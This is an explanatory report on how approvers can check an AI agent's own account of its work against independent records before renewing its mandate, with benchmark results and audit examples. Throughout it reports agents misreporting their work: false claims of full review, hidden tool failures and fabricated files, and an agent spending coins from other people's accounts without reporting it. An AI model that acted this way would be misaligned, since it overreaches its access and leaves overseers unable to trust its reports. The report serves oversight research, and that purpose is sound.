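# Self-reports and independent records in renewing an AI agent's mandate

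## The renewal decision and the records it can rest on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. Many agents finish within an hour, but others run for weeks or months, too long for anyone to approve each step. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent whose standing goal is to find and hire the people who will contribute most to a company in the long run. It screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the final choice and later analyses how the recruits perform. They point out that bias in its choices could be hard to spot and become deeply entrenched.

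Such an agent works under a mandate, which is the goal, permissions and limits that someone gives it for a period. In a smaller, invented case, a firm gives an agent three months to collect its overdue invoices. The agent may read customer accounts, send emails and agree payment plans of up to six months, but it may not grant discounts. After that, the finance director has to decide whether the agent continues. This decision is the renewal, and the person or body that makes it is the approver. An approver can extend the mandate unchanged, end it, or change it, for instance by allowing longer payment plans or requiring a person to sign off each one.

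Renewal can also give an agent more autonomy. The consensus on AI safety that researchers, developers and officials reached in Singapore in 2026 favours graduated autonomy, under which people relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. If an approver misjudges the agent's last three months, the mistake may have larger consequences over the next three, because the agent can do more without approval.

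### What the approver usually sees

The finance director is unlikely to have watched the agent work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap between the agent, which has gone through every step, and the user, who often sees only the final report. In one example, a user asks an agent to download the World Health Organization's malaria report for 2023, but the download tool is not working. An honest agent reports that it could not get the file, while a deceptive one writes its own document, saves it under the expected name and reports a successful download. Guo and colleagues describe the general case as Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), which means that apparent success (Φ) at the goal (g) is greater in the final report (R) than in the steps the agent actually took (τ).

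An agent can behave this way without wanting to stay in service. Guo and colleagues attribute the behaviour to more ordinary causes, including training that favours complete-looking answers and tool errors that reach the model as just another observation. Renewal can also reward the errors. If it depends on a report that the agent writes, an error that flatters the agent prolongs its mandate, while an unflattering one may end it. A firm that renews a dozen agents based on their own reports will tend to keep the ones with the most favourable reports, regardless of why they are favourable.

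Developers already treat agents' misreporting of their work as a fault worth tracking. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 5 models includes scores for "false completion claims". In one mundane case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent changed some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong branch, so the change never reached the request it was meant for.

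### The records and their writers

The earliest record of an agent's work is the log, which the agent usually doesn't write itself. A language model on its own only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, runs the model, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and records each step. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, which separates the harness from the sandbox, where the agent's code runs, and from the session, an append-only log of events. Because the log is outside the harness, it survives if the harness crashes. For the invoice agent, a good log would hold the address and text of every email, the mail tool's reply and the time.

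A log mixes stronger and weaker evidence. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of who can check the records that harnesses write, separates the agent's narration from the tool output that the harness files. Suppose the invoice log contains the sentence "the customer has agreed to pay in March". If the model wrote it, the log shows only that the model wrote it. If it comes from an email that the mail tool fetched, the log is better evidence of the agreement, although the reader still relies on the harness to have filed the email correctly.

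Logs can also have gaps that no reader would notice. Dai and colleagues found one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call. The record it then saves contains only true entries but omits both the reply and the rejection.

A record can have integrity without being complete. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written, and it is complete if it contains every event of the kind it is meant to contain. Engineers can protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit is detectable when someone checks the chain against a copy held elsewhere. This check does not reveal events that the harness never recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats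 the distinction as central to checking any statement about an agent, and warns that vendors often present signed logs as if they guaranteed both integrity and completeness.

Chan and colleagues made an early case for keeping activity logs, both by the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, and by the providers of the tools the agent calls. The deployer can see how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the provider can see what the agent did with the tool. The logs could range from high-level summaries to records of every action. Fuller logs are more useful, but they cost more to keep and analyse, and they expose more about the people the agent works for. Some harms surface only after an agent has stopped, so its logs may have to be kept beyond that point. Where one agent continues the work of another, someone may have to join their logs. This matters for renewal because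 a firm may well replace the underlying model halfway through a mandate. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

Two and a half years later the idea has become fairly standard. The Singapore consensus lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected, and that deployers protect the logs against tampering. The law is moving more slowly. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but according to Zhao this starts in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, and the article does not specify which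 records would settle a given claim. Many agents will fall outside the high-risk category.

A second kind of record comes from a source that neither the agent nor its harness controls. Zhao's main examples are a mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through and which logs the recipient and time, and an authorization server, which issues permissions and logs who approved them. The finance director also has the bank statement. If the agent reports £410,000 collected, the director can compare that with the bank's figure, which does not depend on anything the agent or its harness wrote.

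Independent records capture only part of what an agent does. An email gateway, for example, logs only the emails that pass through it, so an email sent by another route never appears. The log doesn't show why an email was sent, and if the agent shares an account with a member of staff, it may not show which of them sent it. Such records exist only if somebody routes the agent's actions through a component that keeps them.

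The self-report, the agent's own written account of what it did and achieved, usually comes at the end. It can include things that no gateway records, such as why the agent offered one customer a payment plan and refused another, which cases it found doubtful, and what it would do differently. An approver can use these statements to decide where to look, and can check some of them, but they are still only the agent's account, and repeating a claim in the report adds no evidence for it.

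After three months, an agent may not remember what it did. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. The usual remedies Anthropic lists are to have the model save a summary of its work so far or have the harness remove old tool results. Both involve irreversible decisions about what to keep. In a separate post on coding sessions of several hours, Anthropic describes agents that pass written notes from one session to the next. An agent at the end of such a chain has only the notes to go on for the earlier work, unless it can read the log again, as Anthropic's hosted service allows. So it matters whether the agent writes its report from the full log or from what is left in its context.

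Another person or model can instead write the account of the agent's work from the records. The writer of such a third-party summary has no mandate at stake, but the summary can't include anything missing from the records. The writer also has to choose what to include, which can lead to the faults of selection described below.

An audit goes further than a summary because it ends in a judgement. Someone other than the agent checks what the agent did against the records and the mandate. Zhao models this on the assurance engagement, the procedure by which accountants test a company's statements. Before accepting an engagement, an accountant asks whether there are suitable criteria and whether the evidence can be obtained. The policy in the agent's mandate supplies the criteria, and the records supply the evidence. An auditor can test an instruction such as "no discounts" against the bank statement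 and the invoices, but "treat customers well" gives them little to test.

When auditors cannot settle a question because a record is missing, they should report the question as open. Even complete records cannot establish some things, such as what a person who clicked "approve" understood at the time. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) concludes that the record of a decision resting on unsettled claims should state what it does not establish. A renewal file could do the same.

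### How a true report can mislead

An approver who has confirmed every sentence of a report may still be misled by its framing, which is the choice of wording or reference point used to present a fact. The invoice agent, which collected £410,000 of £500,000 in overdue debt, can write that it recovered 82% of the debt or that £90,000 remains unpaid after three months of effort. Psychologists have run many experiments on how much such wording affects decisions.

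Selective emphasis misleads by giving true facts unequal prominence. Suppose the report opens with two paragraphs on the firm's largest debtor, who paid in full, and mentions in the last line of an appendix that eleven customers closed their accounts after receiving the agent's reminders. The report includes both facts, but a busy finance director will take in only the one about the debtor.

An omission is an action or result that the agent leaves out of its report, whether or not it intends to mislead. For example, the agent might give one customer a 5% discount and not report it.

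An omission from the agent's report is misleading if the missing fact would have changed the renewal decision, and otherwise it is honest. Accountants use a similar test to decide whether a missing item is material. Any report has to omit something, since a three-month log may run to tens of thousands of entries, and the agent can leave out the text of its routine reminders without harm. The discount matters because the mandate forbade discounts, and a finance director who learned of it would probably have tightened the permissions or asked how it happened. The test doesn't depend on the agent's motives, because the approver is as badly informed if the discount dropped out when the harness trimmed the agent's context as if the agent had hidden it.

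The test is hard to apply because whoever writes the report has to predict what the approver would care about. One finance director would want to know that the agent sent a customer the same demand twice in a day, while another would consider it too minor to report. Approvers can help by listing, before the work starts, the events they want to hear about, however small.

A false statement is in some ways easier to check than an omission. If the agent writes "I granted no discounts", the checker can look that statement up, and if the agent's own log contradicts it, the statement is an overclaim. To find an omission, the checker has to start with the records, pick out what mattered and see whether the report included it. Zhao notes that auditing standards separate these two tests. Occurrence means that recorded events happened, and completeness means that every event was recorded. Both tests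 can miss framing and selective emphasis, because each fact is true and present.

### Who should write the report

The simplest course is to let the agent write the report on its own work. A self-report takes little effort to produce and can explain choices that other records only list, and an agent with access to its full log can cover months of work in a page. Self-reporting also has respectable precedents, since managers write the company reports on which shareholders judge them.

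The opposite approach is to base the decision on records that the agent did not write. The agent then supplies none of the evidence used to decide its renewal, and gaps in its account cannot mislead an approver who does not rely on it. However, someone must read a large amount of material that explains very little and omits actions that left no outside trace.

One compromise is to treat the report like company accounts, so that the agent writes it and someone else checks it before the approver relies on it. This keeps the agent's explanations and should catch many of the false statements. It takes more work than a self-report alone, and a checker who verifies only the statements in the report will miss the discount that it leaves out.

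## How accurate agents' reports of their own work are

The more often agents' self-reports are wrong, the more checking they need. Several research groups have measured how often this happens by comparing agents' reports with logs of the same work. They mostly studied coding agents in single sessions, so their figures are only a rough guide to an agent that collects invoices for three months.

### Claims to have read everything

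The most direct test is OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing jobs introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Each job asks for a one-page brief on a collection of files. The jobs are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519). The researchers didn't break any tools or hide any files. Even the largest collection filled only about three quarters of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so none of these models had to skip files for lack of space. The instructions asked agents to state how they had scoped the review.

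Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program used each run's log to identify which files the agent had touched, counting a file if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its helpers. If the agent had left any files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 read its report and labeled it an overclaim, an omission or an admission. "Overclaim" meant that the agent falsely said it had read everything, "omission" that it didn't say this but didn't mention the gap either, and "admission" that it told the user about the gap.

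Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Of the reports on those runs, 409 (52.8%) were overclaims, 213 (27.5%) were omissions and 152 (19.6%) were admissions. Overclaims and omissions are both misleading because they leave the reader believing the review was complete, or at least with no reason to doubt it. Together they made up 80.4% of the reports on incomplete work.

| Model | Complete runs | Admissions | Omissions | Overclaims | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
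|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
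| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

Grok-4.6's reports rarely made a false claim of full coverage but often omitted gaps in its coverage, while Claude Opus 5's reports either disclosed the gaps or falsely stated that there were none. Since a false statement is easier to check than an omission, misleading reports from Opus 5 should be easier to catch than those from Grok-4.6.

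Some of the overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. The omissions were often subtler. GPT-5.6-terra told its user that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. The admissions show that the same models can do better. After reading 74 of the proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its review.

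The three labels depend on a model's reading of each report. When the researchers repeated every judgement eight times, the model gave the same label each time for 705 of the 774 runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a misleading report was an overclaim or an omission. The model's labels were therefore largely consistent, but the paper does not compare them with human readers' judgements. The coverage figures are more reliable because the program computes them from the logs without any model's judgement.

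### What a claim of completion is worth

An approver usually has an agent's claim that its work is complete and wants to know whether it is true. The OverclaimBench counts allow a rough answer, although the judge never examined what agents claimed in the 366 complete runs. If agents claimed completeness in all of those runs, they made 775 such claims, of which 366 (47%) were true. This assumption favors the agents, because each complete run without such a claim would reduce the number of true claims and leave all 409 false ones. If agents claimed completeness in only half of the complete runs, 31% of their claims would be true.

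The definition of a complete run is also generous, since an agent had to read only one line of each file. Agents read every line in just 19.3% of runs, or about 220. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol read at least part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of the lines, and still reported that it had read them all. If "complete" meant reading every line, and the same 775 reports claimed it, 28% of the claims would be true.

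An approver who knew these results but hadn't read the report would put the chance of a complete review at 32%. The claim should raise that to 47% at most, so the review would still be more likely incomplete than complete.

These percentages apply to jobs that the researchers made demanding on purpose. They used large collections and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. The worth of a claim depends heavily on how often the agent finishes. If c is the share of jobs that an agent completes, and f is the share of incomplete jobs that it falsely reports as complete, then the share of its completion claims that are true is

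c / (c + (1 − c) × f),

again assuming that it claims completion whenever it has finished. With the OverclaimBench values, c = 0.321 and f = 0.528, this gives 47%. An agent that finished 90% of its jobs and misreported the rest just as often would be right in about 94% of its claims.

The same reporting habit could be nearly harmless in an agent that sends routine reminders and serious in one that has to review every disputed invoice. The finance director can't tell from the report alone which case applies, because the agent may be misreporting its completion rate.

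### Missed defects and helper agents

A false claim about coverage matters most when the unread part contains something important. Each collection had between one and four planted defects, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times that rate, and those that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial.

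Whether agents reported a defect depended mostly on what they had read. They reported it 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. But reading everything did not guarantee a sound check. In some runs of the proof review, the agent restated a faulty step in its correct form, as if the file contained the usual version of the argument, and then certified the proof. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it opened every customer's account and then described the standard payment terms instead of the terms in the file.

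Agents can also hand part of the work to subagents, other AI agents that work on the main agent's behalf. The final report is then second-hand, since the main agent may not have seen the files itself. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600.

Subagents improved the work. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The Claude models accounted for this rise, while the GPT models gave misleading reports in nearly all incomplete runs, with or without subagents. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, and the number of reports admitting that the review was incomplete fell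 from 66 to 12. An approver would therefore see fewer misleading reports overall, but would rarely be warned when a review done with subagents was incomplete.

Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document it publishes on the model's testing and risks. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the card states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Developers' scores for false claims of completed work could help an approver choose a model, but each score depends on what the developer tested and what it counted as a false claim.

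More capable models do not necessarily report their work more honestly. The experiment found no effect of capability on how often incomplete reviews were misleading, within either the Claude or the GPT family. More capable models may still produce fewer false reports overall if they finish more of their work.

### Failures that agents conceal

Agents could have completed the tasks in OverclaimBench, whereas Guo and colleagues studied what agents report when they can't complete a task. They wrote 200 tasks around broken tools, missing files and unsuitable sources, and used them to test 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

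When the file-reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but lacked the information they needed, the average rose to 76.4%. One agent could not find the dose of the drug Xarelto in the file, but gave a specific figure with a plausible explanation.

In other tasks, a readable file with a similar name sat beside the one the user had asked for. In 53.6% of cases, agents answered from the substitute without saying so. Agents did worst when asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist. They did not report the failed download in 60.7% of cases, and in 45.0% they wrote the document themselves and treated it as the real one. Guo and colleagues counted a file as fabricated only if neither the file nor the agent's report contained any hint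 that it was synthetic.

GPT-5's honesty varied with the kind of failure. It never hid that a document did not exist, and it labelled any substitute it wrote as a substitute. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to reduce deception, which Guo and colleagues think likely explains these good results. But when the document existed and the download tool was missing, GPT-5 failed to report the problem in 72.5% of cases. An approver who tests an agent on only one kind of failure could therefore overestimate how honestly it reports others.

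Agents were also more likely to leave a failed download unreported when another task followed it. Removing the second task cut the rate of unreported failures from 90% to 70% for a DeepSeek model and from 90% to 76.3% for Kimi-k2, but the rate barely changed for GLM-4.5. A three-month mandate includes far more than two tasks, and an agent may easily leave a failure in the first week out of a report that is mostly about the twelfth week, though the experiment did not test sequences that long.

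The researchers had blocked the intended way to complete most of these tasks, so the percentages measure what agents report after a failure, not how often agents fail in normal use. Explicitly telling agents to report problems lowered the rates but did not eliminate the behaviour.

### Reports from everyday coding work

The largest body of evidence on ordinary use comes from developers' published conversations with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 after a second check. In 22.58% of these episodes the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early.

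That figure, which is not a share of sessions, amounts to about 3,640 episodes. Some sessions contained several, so developers objected to a misreport in at most 18% of sessions. The true rate of misreporting could be higher, because the method misses false reports that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment. The sample also leaves out private projects and anyone who preferred not to publish their logs.

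In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the evidence showed that it had not. In the invoice case, an example would be the agent reporting that it had offered no discounts when the emails showed one.

Developers caught these errors because they were present while the agent worked. Across all types of episode, when the resolution was visible, the developer had to push back 91.49% of the time, and the agent corrected itself unprompted 2.99% of the time. An agent that works unattended for months gets little of this correction, so its errors may stay in its notes and reach the final report.

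Misreporting grew as a share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026, even though objections became rarer overall. The increase partly reflects a shift in the data toward command-line agents, where misreporting makes up 26.66% of objections, compared with 20.36% for agents in code editors. Tang and colleagues found no significant rise within either group.

### How much of the work a report covers

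A report can also be accurate but cover very little. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured this in 5,115 real coding sessions that had both a log and a final report. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study, so the two studies' results are not fully independent.

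They define omission as the share of logged actions to which no claim in the report refers:

omission = 1 − (actions that the report refers to / all actions in the log).

On average, the reports left out a share of 0.906 of the logged actions, so a typical report mentioned roughly one action in eleven. A language model that saw each report without the log then listed the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. Comparing that list with the log gave a recoverability score, which averaged 0.202 on a scale where 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction.

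An honest report can omit 90% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so it counts a four-claim report on 59 actions as omitting at least 93% of them. Recoverability has a similar limit, since a list of four correct actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59. If an agent opens thirty files while looking for one fault, a good report will name the fault and leave out most of the files.

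Neither measure shows whether a missing action would have changed the approver's decision, but the figures do show that a reader can learn little about the process from the report alone. A sparse report doesn't signal a problem with the work either, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

A more worrying result concerns whether agents' reports describe their work or their plans. Agents often state a plan before they start, and in the sessions with a usable plan, they did not carry out 27.7% of the planned steps on average. Departing from a plan can be good practice, since an agent learns things as it works. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how well the sequence of actions in the report fitted within the plan, and subtracted how well it fitted within the log. A positive difference means that the report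 resembles the plan more closely than the log.

Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports in general did not favour the plan. But the result rose steadily as the work departed from the plan (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but shifted towards the plan when agents abandoned it. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, the log and the report.

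Suppose the invoice agent plans to check each disputed invoice against the contract before sending a reminder, then drops the check because it takes too long. A report that drifted toward the plan would still say that the agent checked each invoice and then sent the reminder. The finance director, who approved the plan, would find nothing odd in it. The evidence for this drift is still fairly coarse, because it compares only broad types of action and most reports contain few claims. It also can't show whether an agent intended to mislead.

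Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also set out to measure false claims, but their method failed validation. They used a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) to judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not match. The researchers then classified 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's answers. The model classified 66 as supported, and the researchers 36. The two sets of judgements agreed on only 55 claims, for a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

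The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the human coding rejected, and rejected only seven that the human coding accepted. One unsupported claim was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. In another, the agent said it had created a request to merge code, but the log showed it only inspecting existing work.

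Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat the model's overall estimate, that 35.3% of claims lacked support, only as a minimum. The omission result still holds, because a lenient judge would link too many actions to claims and so underestimate omission. Anyone planning to check a renewal report with a language model should first compare its verdicts with a person's on a sample of claims.

### Two incidents

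Individual cases can't show how often such errors occur, but they show what the errors look like to an approver. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, storage and shell access. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it, Ash wiped its own local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

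The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote a long public account that included the line "Nuclear options work", repeating the mistake from its first report. The agent's log of its own commands might not have shown the mistake, since the wipe did take place. Settling whether the email still existed required checking the provider's mailbox, a record outside the agent. Shapira and colleagues mention several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task and the state of the system contradicted it. They set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are.

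In the other incident, an agent's final report was true but had a serious gap, because it left out where the agent got the coins it used. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, a Tom's Guide article based on OpenAI's report, says that an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype during training. It needed coins for Sepolia, a network where developers test software with coins that have no real value. When it couldn't get any from the usual free sources, it wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough coins and spent some of them. It had briefly questioned whether this was ethical and decided that the coins were effectively abandoned.

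The omission would matter in any renewal decision because the agent had used someone else's account without permission, even though no one lost anything of value. The incident happened on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered it three months later, on 25 September. A finance director who renewed a three-month mandate based on the final report would have done so before anyone knew about the incident. Unlike the final report, the model's recorded reasoning included both the doubt and the decision to go ahead.

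### Why agents overclaim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers two explanations, both based on training. One is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers improve models partly by grading their attempts at tasks, and a grader who can't verify the work may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. A model trained on those grades learns to sound confident. OpenAI has similarly attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Developers often give a single score for a whole task, which may add to the problem because the score rewards any false statements in a successful attempt along with the rest of it.

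The alternative is a misgeneralised goal, meaning that the model learned a goal that led to the same behaviour as the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour later. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported, nothing in training distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model that had learned only to claim completion would show no fault until it was given a job as tedious as reading 519 documents.

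The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If poor grading is to blame, developers could let graders see the whole log. If the training tasks were too easy, better grading of the same tasks would change little, and developers would need tasks on which agents tend to stop early. OverclaimBench tested neither explanation. After o3, OpenAI tried training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models nevertheless misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This suggests the training did not carry over well to long tasks that are possible, but the size of its effect is unknown without an otherwise identical model that skipped it.

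Some experimental evidence suggests that the weak signalling of tool errors also contributes. Guo and colleagues report in their conference presentation that when they gave an agent a dedicated tool for declaring failure, the share of broken-tool cases in which it did not disclose the problem fell from 92.5% to 25.0%. Undisclosed use of a substitute file fell only from 52.5% to 45.0%, so a clearer way to report failure helps with some kinds of concealment much more than others.

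Forgetting is another source of error in long mandates, but it hardly figures in these studies. OverclaimBench largely excluded it by keeping the collections small enough to fit in context. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of episodes to lost context, in sessions where developers typically sent three to five messages. None of the studies tested the effect of renewal, because the agents had no mandate that depended on a favourable report.

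## Deciding which record would settle each claim

"The agent stayed within its mandate" is probably the most important statement in a renewal report, but nobody can check it as it stands because it doesn't specify which version of the mandate applied, which actions are covered or what evidence would show it to be false. Zhao calls a claim auditable when someone has specified four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a decision rule that links findings to verdicts. The checker must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies none of the four. The claim needs to identify who writes the records because a reader's trust in a record should depend on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

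The invoice agent's mandate contains several rules, so the finance director needs several claims. For the ban on discounts, the four elements might look like this:

| Element | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Mandate of 1 July, version 1: the agent may not agree to close an invoice for less than its full amount |
| Actions and period | All invoices on the overdue list that closed between 1 July and 30 September |
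| Records and writers | Overdue list of 1 July and ledger (accounts department); emails (the IT team's mail archive); payments (the bank) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if an invoice closed short and the archive shows that the agent agreed to it; supported if the bank received the full amount of every closed invoice; otherwise undecidable |

The rewritten claim covers less than the original sentence because it misses any discount that the agent has promised but the customer hasn't yet taken. The director may therefore want a second claim about what the agent offered in its emails. The rewritten claim also assumes that the agent can't edit the ledger. If it can, the ledger isn't independent of the agent, and the check has to rest on the other records. And if the firm replaced the underlying model in August, "the agent" was two different systems. To detect this, Zhao would compare the identifiers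 of the model, tools and approval settings in the log with those in force at the time.

### Three possible verdicts

A claim that every action complied with a policy gets one of three verdicts. It is "supported" if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. It is "contradicted" if the records establish at least one violation. In all other cases it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. When a violation would consist of an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, a gap in the record counts against the agent only if the record is otherwise complete for the period.

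The third verdict is older than AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) gave each basic statement about a log the value true, false or unknown, because real logs have gaps. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents' actions and prove that a single missing field can make a rule undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, four thousand entries reading "payment plan agreed" can't show whether the agent kept to the six-month limit if none gives the plan's length.

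An approver in a hurry may read "undecidable" as "nothing wrong". *Operational Identity* (2026), which uses similar verdicts for a different kind of audit, treats an undecided result as equivalent to no examination. Otherwise, a system that nobody can examine, perhaps because its owner cites trade secrets, would look the same as one that passed.

### The external-email case

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a constructed example. A firm has an agent that summarises the documents in one folder and emails them, and states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each of these emails must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attached file's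 fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch.

Three systems keep logs that bear on the claim: the agent keeps its own, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The agent's settings show that it could email any domain and that someone had configured an approval step, but not what it sent in March.

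For one email, the three records agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and fingerprint. That email complied with P-7. The March claim isn't supported until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

Another email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but lists no grant, and the server's log has no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the whole March claim. The confirmation doesn't change this, because the agent's own interface wrote it and it shows only that the interface logged a click under someone's account. The person may well have meant to send the email, but P-7 required a grant.

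A third email also has no grant in the agent's log, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the person may have approved a grant that the lost log recorded. Zhao would report the loss separately, as a fault in the firm's record-keeping.

In the last example, the agent's log passes every check of its signature and hash chain, and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the agent's account, a discrepancy nobody would have noticed without it. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a member of staff may have used the same account. This email also stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent it, identifies the sender.

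Zhao wrote these records for teaching and ran no agent. The case therefore shows how the method works, but not how often real records would yield a verdict. Zhao suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations and then delete records, but has not run it.

### Why a log without violations doesn't prove compliance

The fourth email illustrates a general limit, which Zhao proves under these assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records, which may leave out actions it took but never include ones it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported" only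 when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose March went one of two ways. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants, and logged both. In the second, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

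The same argument works for any log the agent keeps. Either the claim is already false, or the agent could have committed one more violation and left it out of the log. So if a violation could always have happened without changing any independent record, no sound rule can classify the claim as supported.

Approvals need independent records for the same reason. If the mandate requires a person to sign off each payment plan, and only the agent's log records the signatures, the log could look the same for a plan that nobody signed. The independent record also has to include the plan's terms, since otherwise the approval could belong to a different plan.

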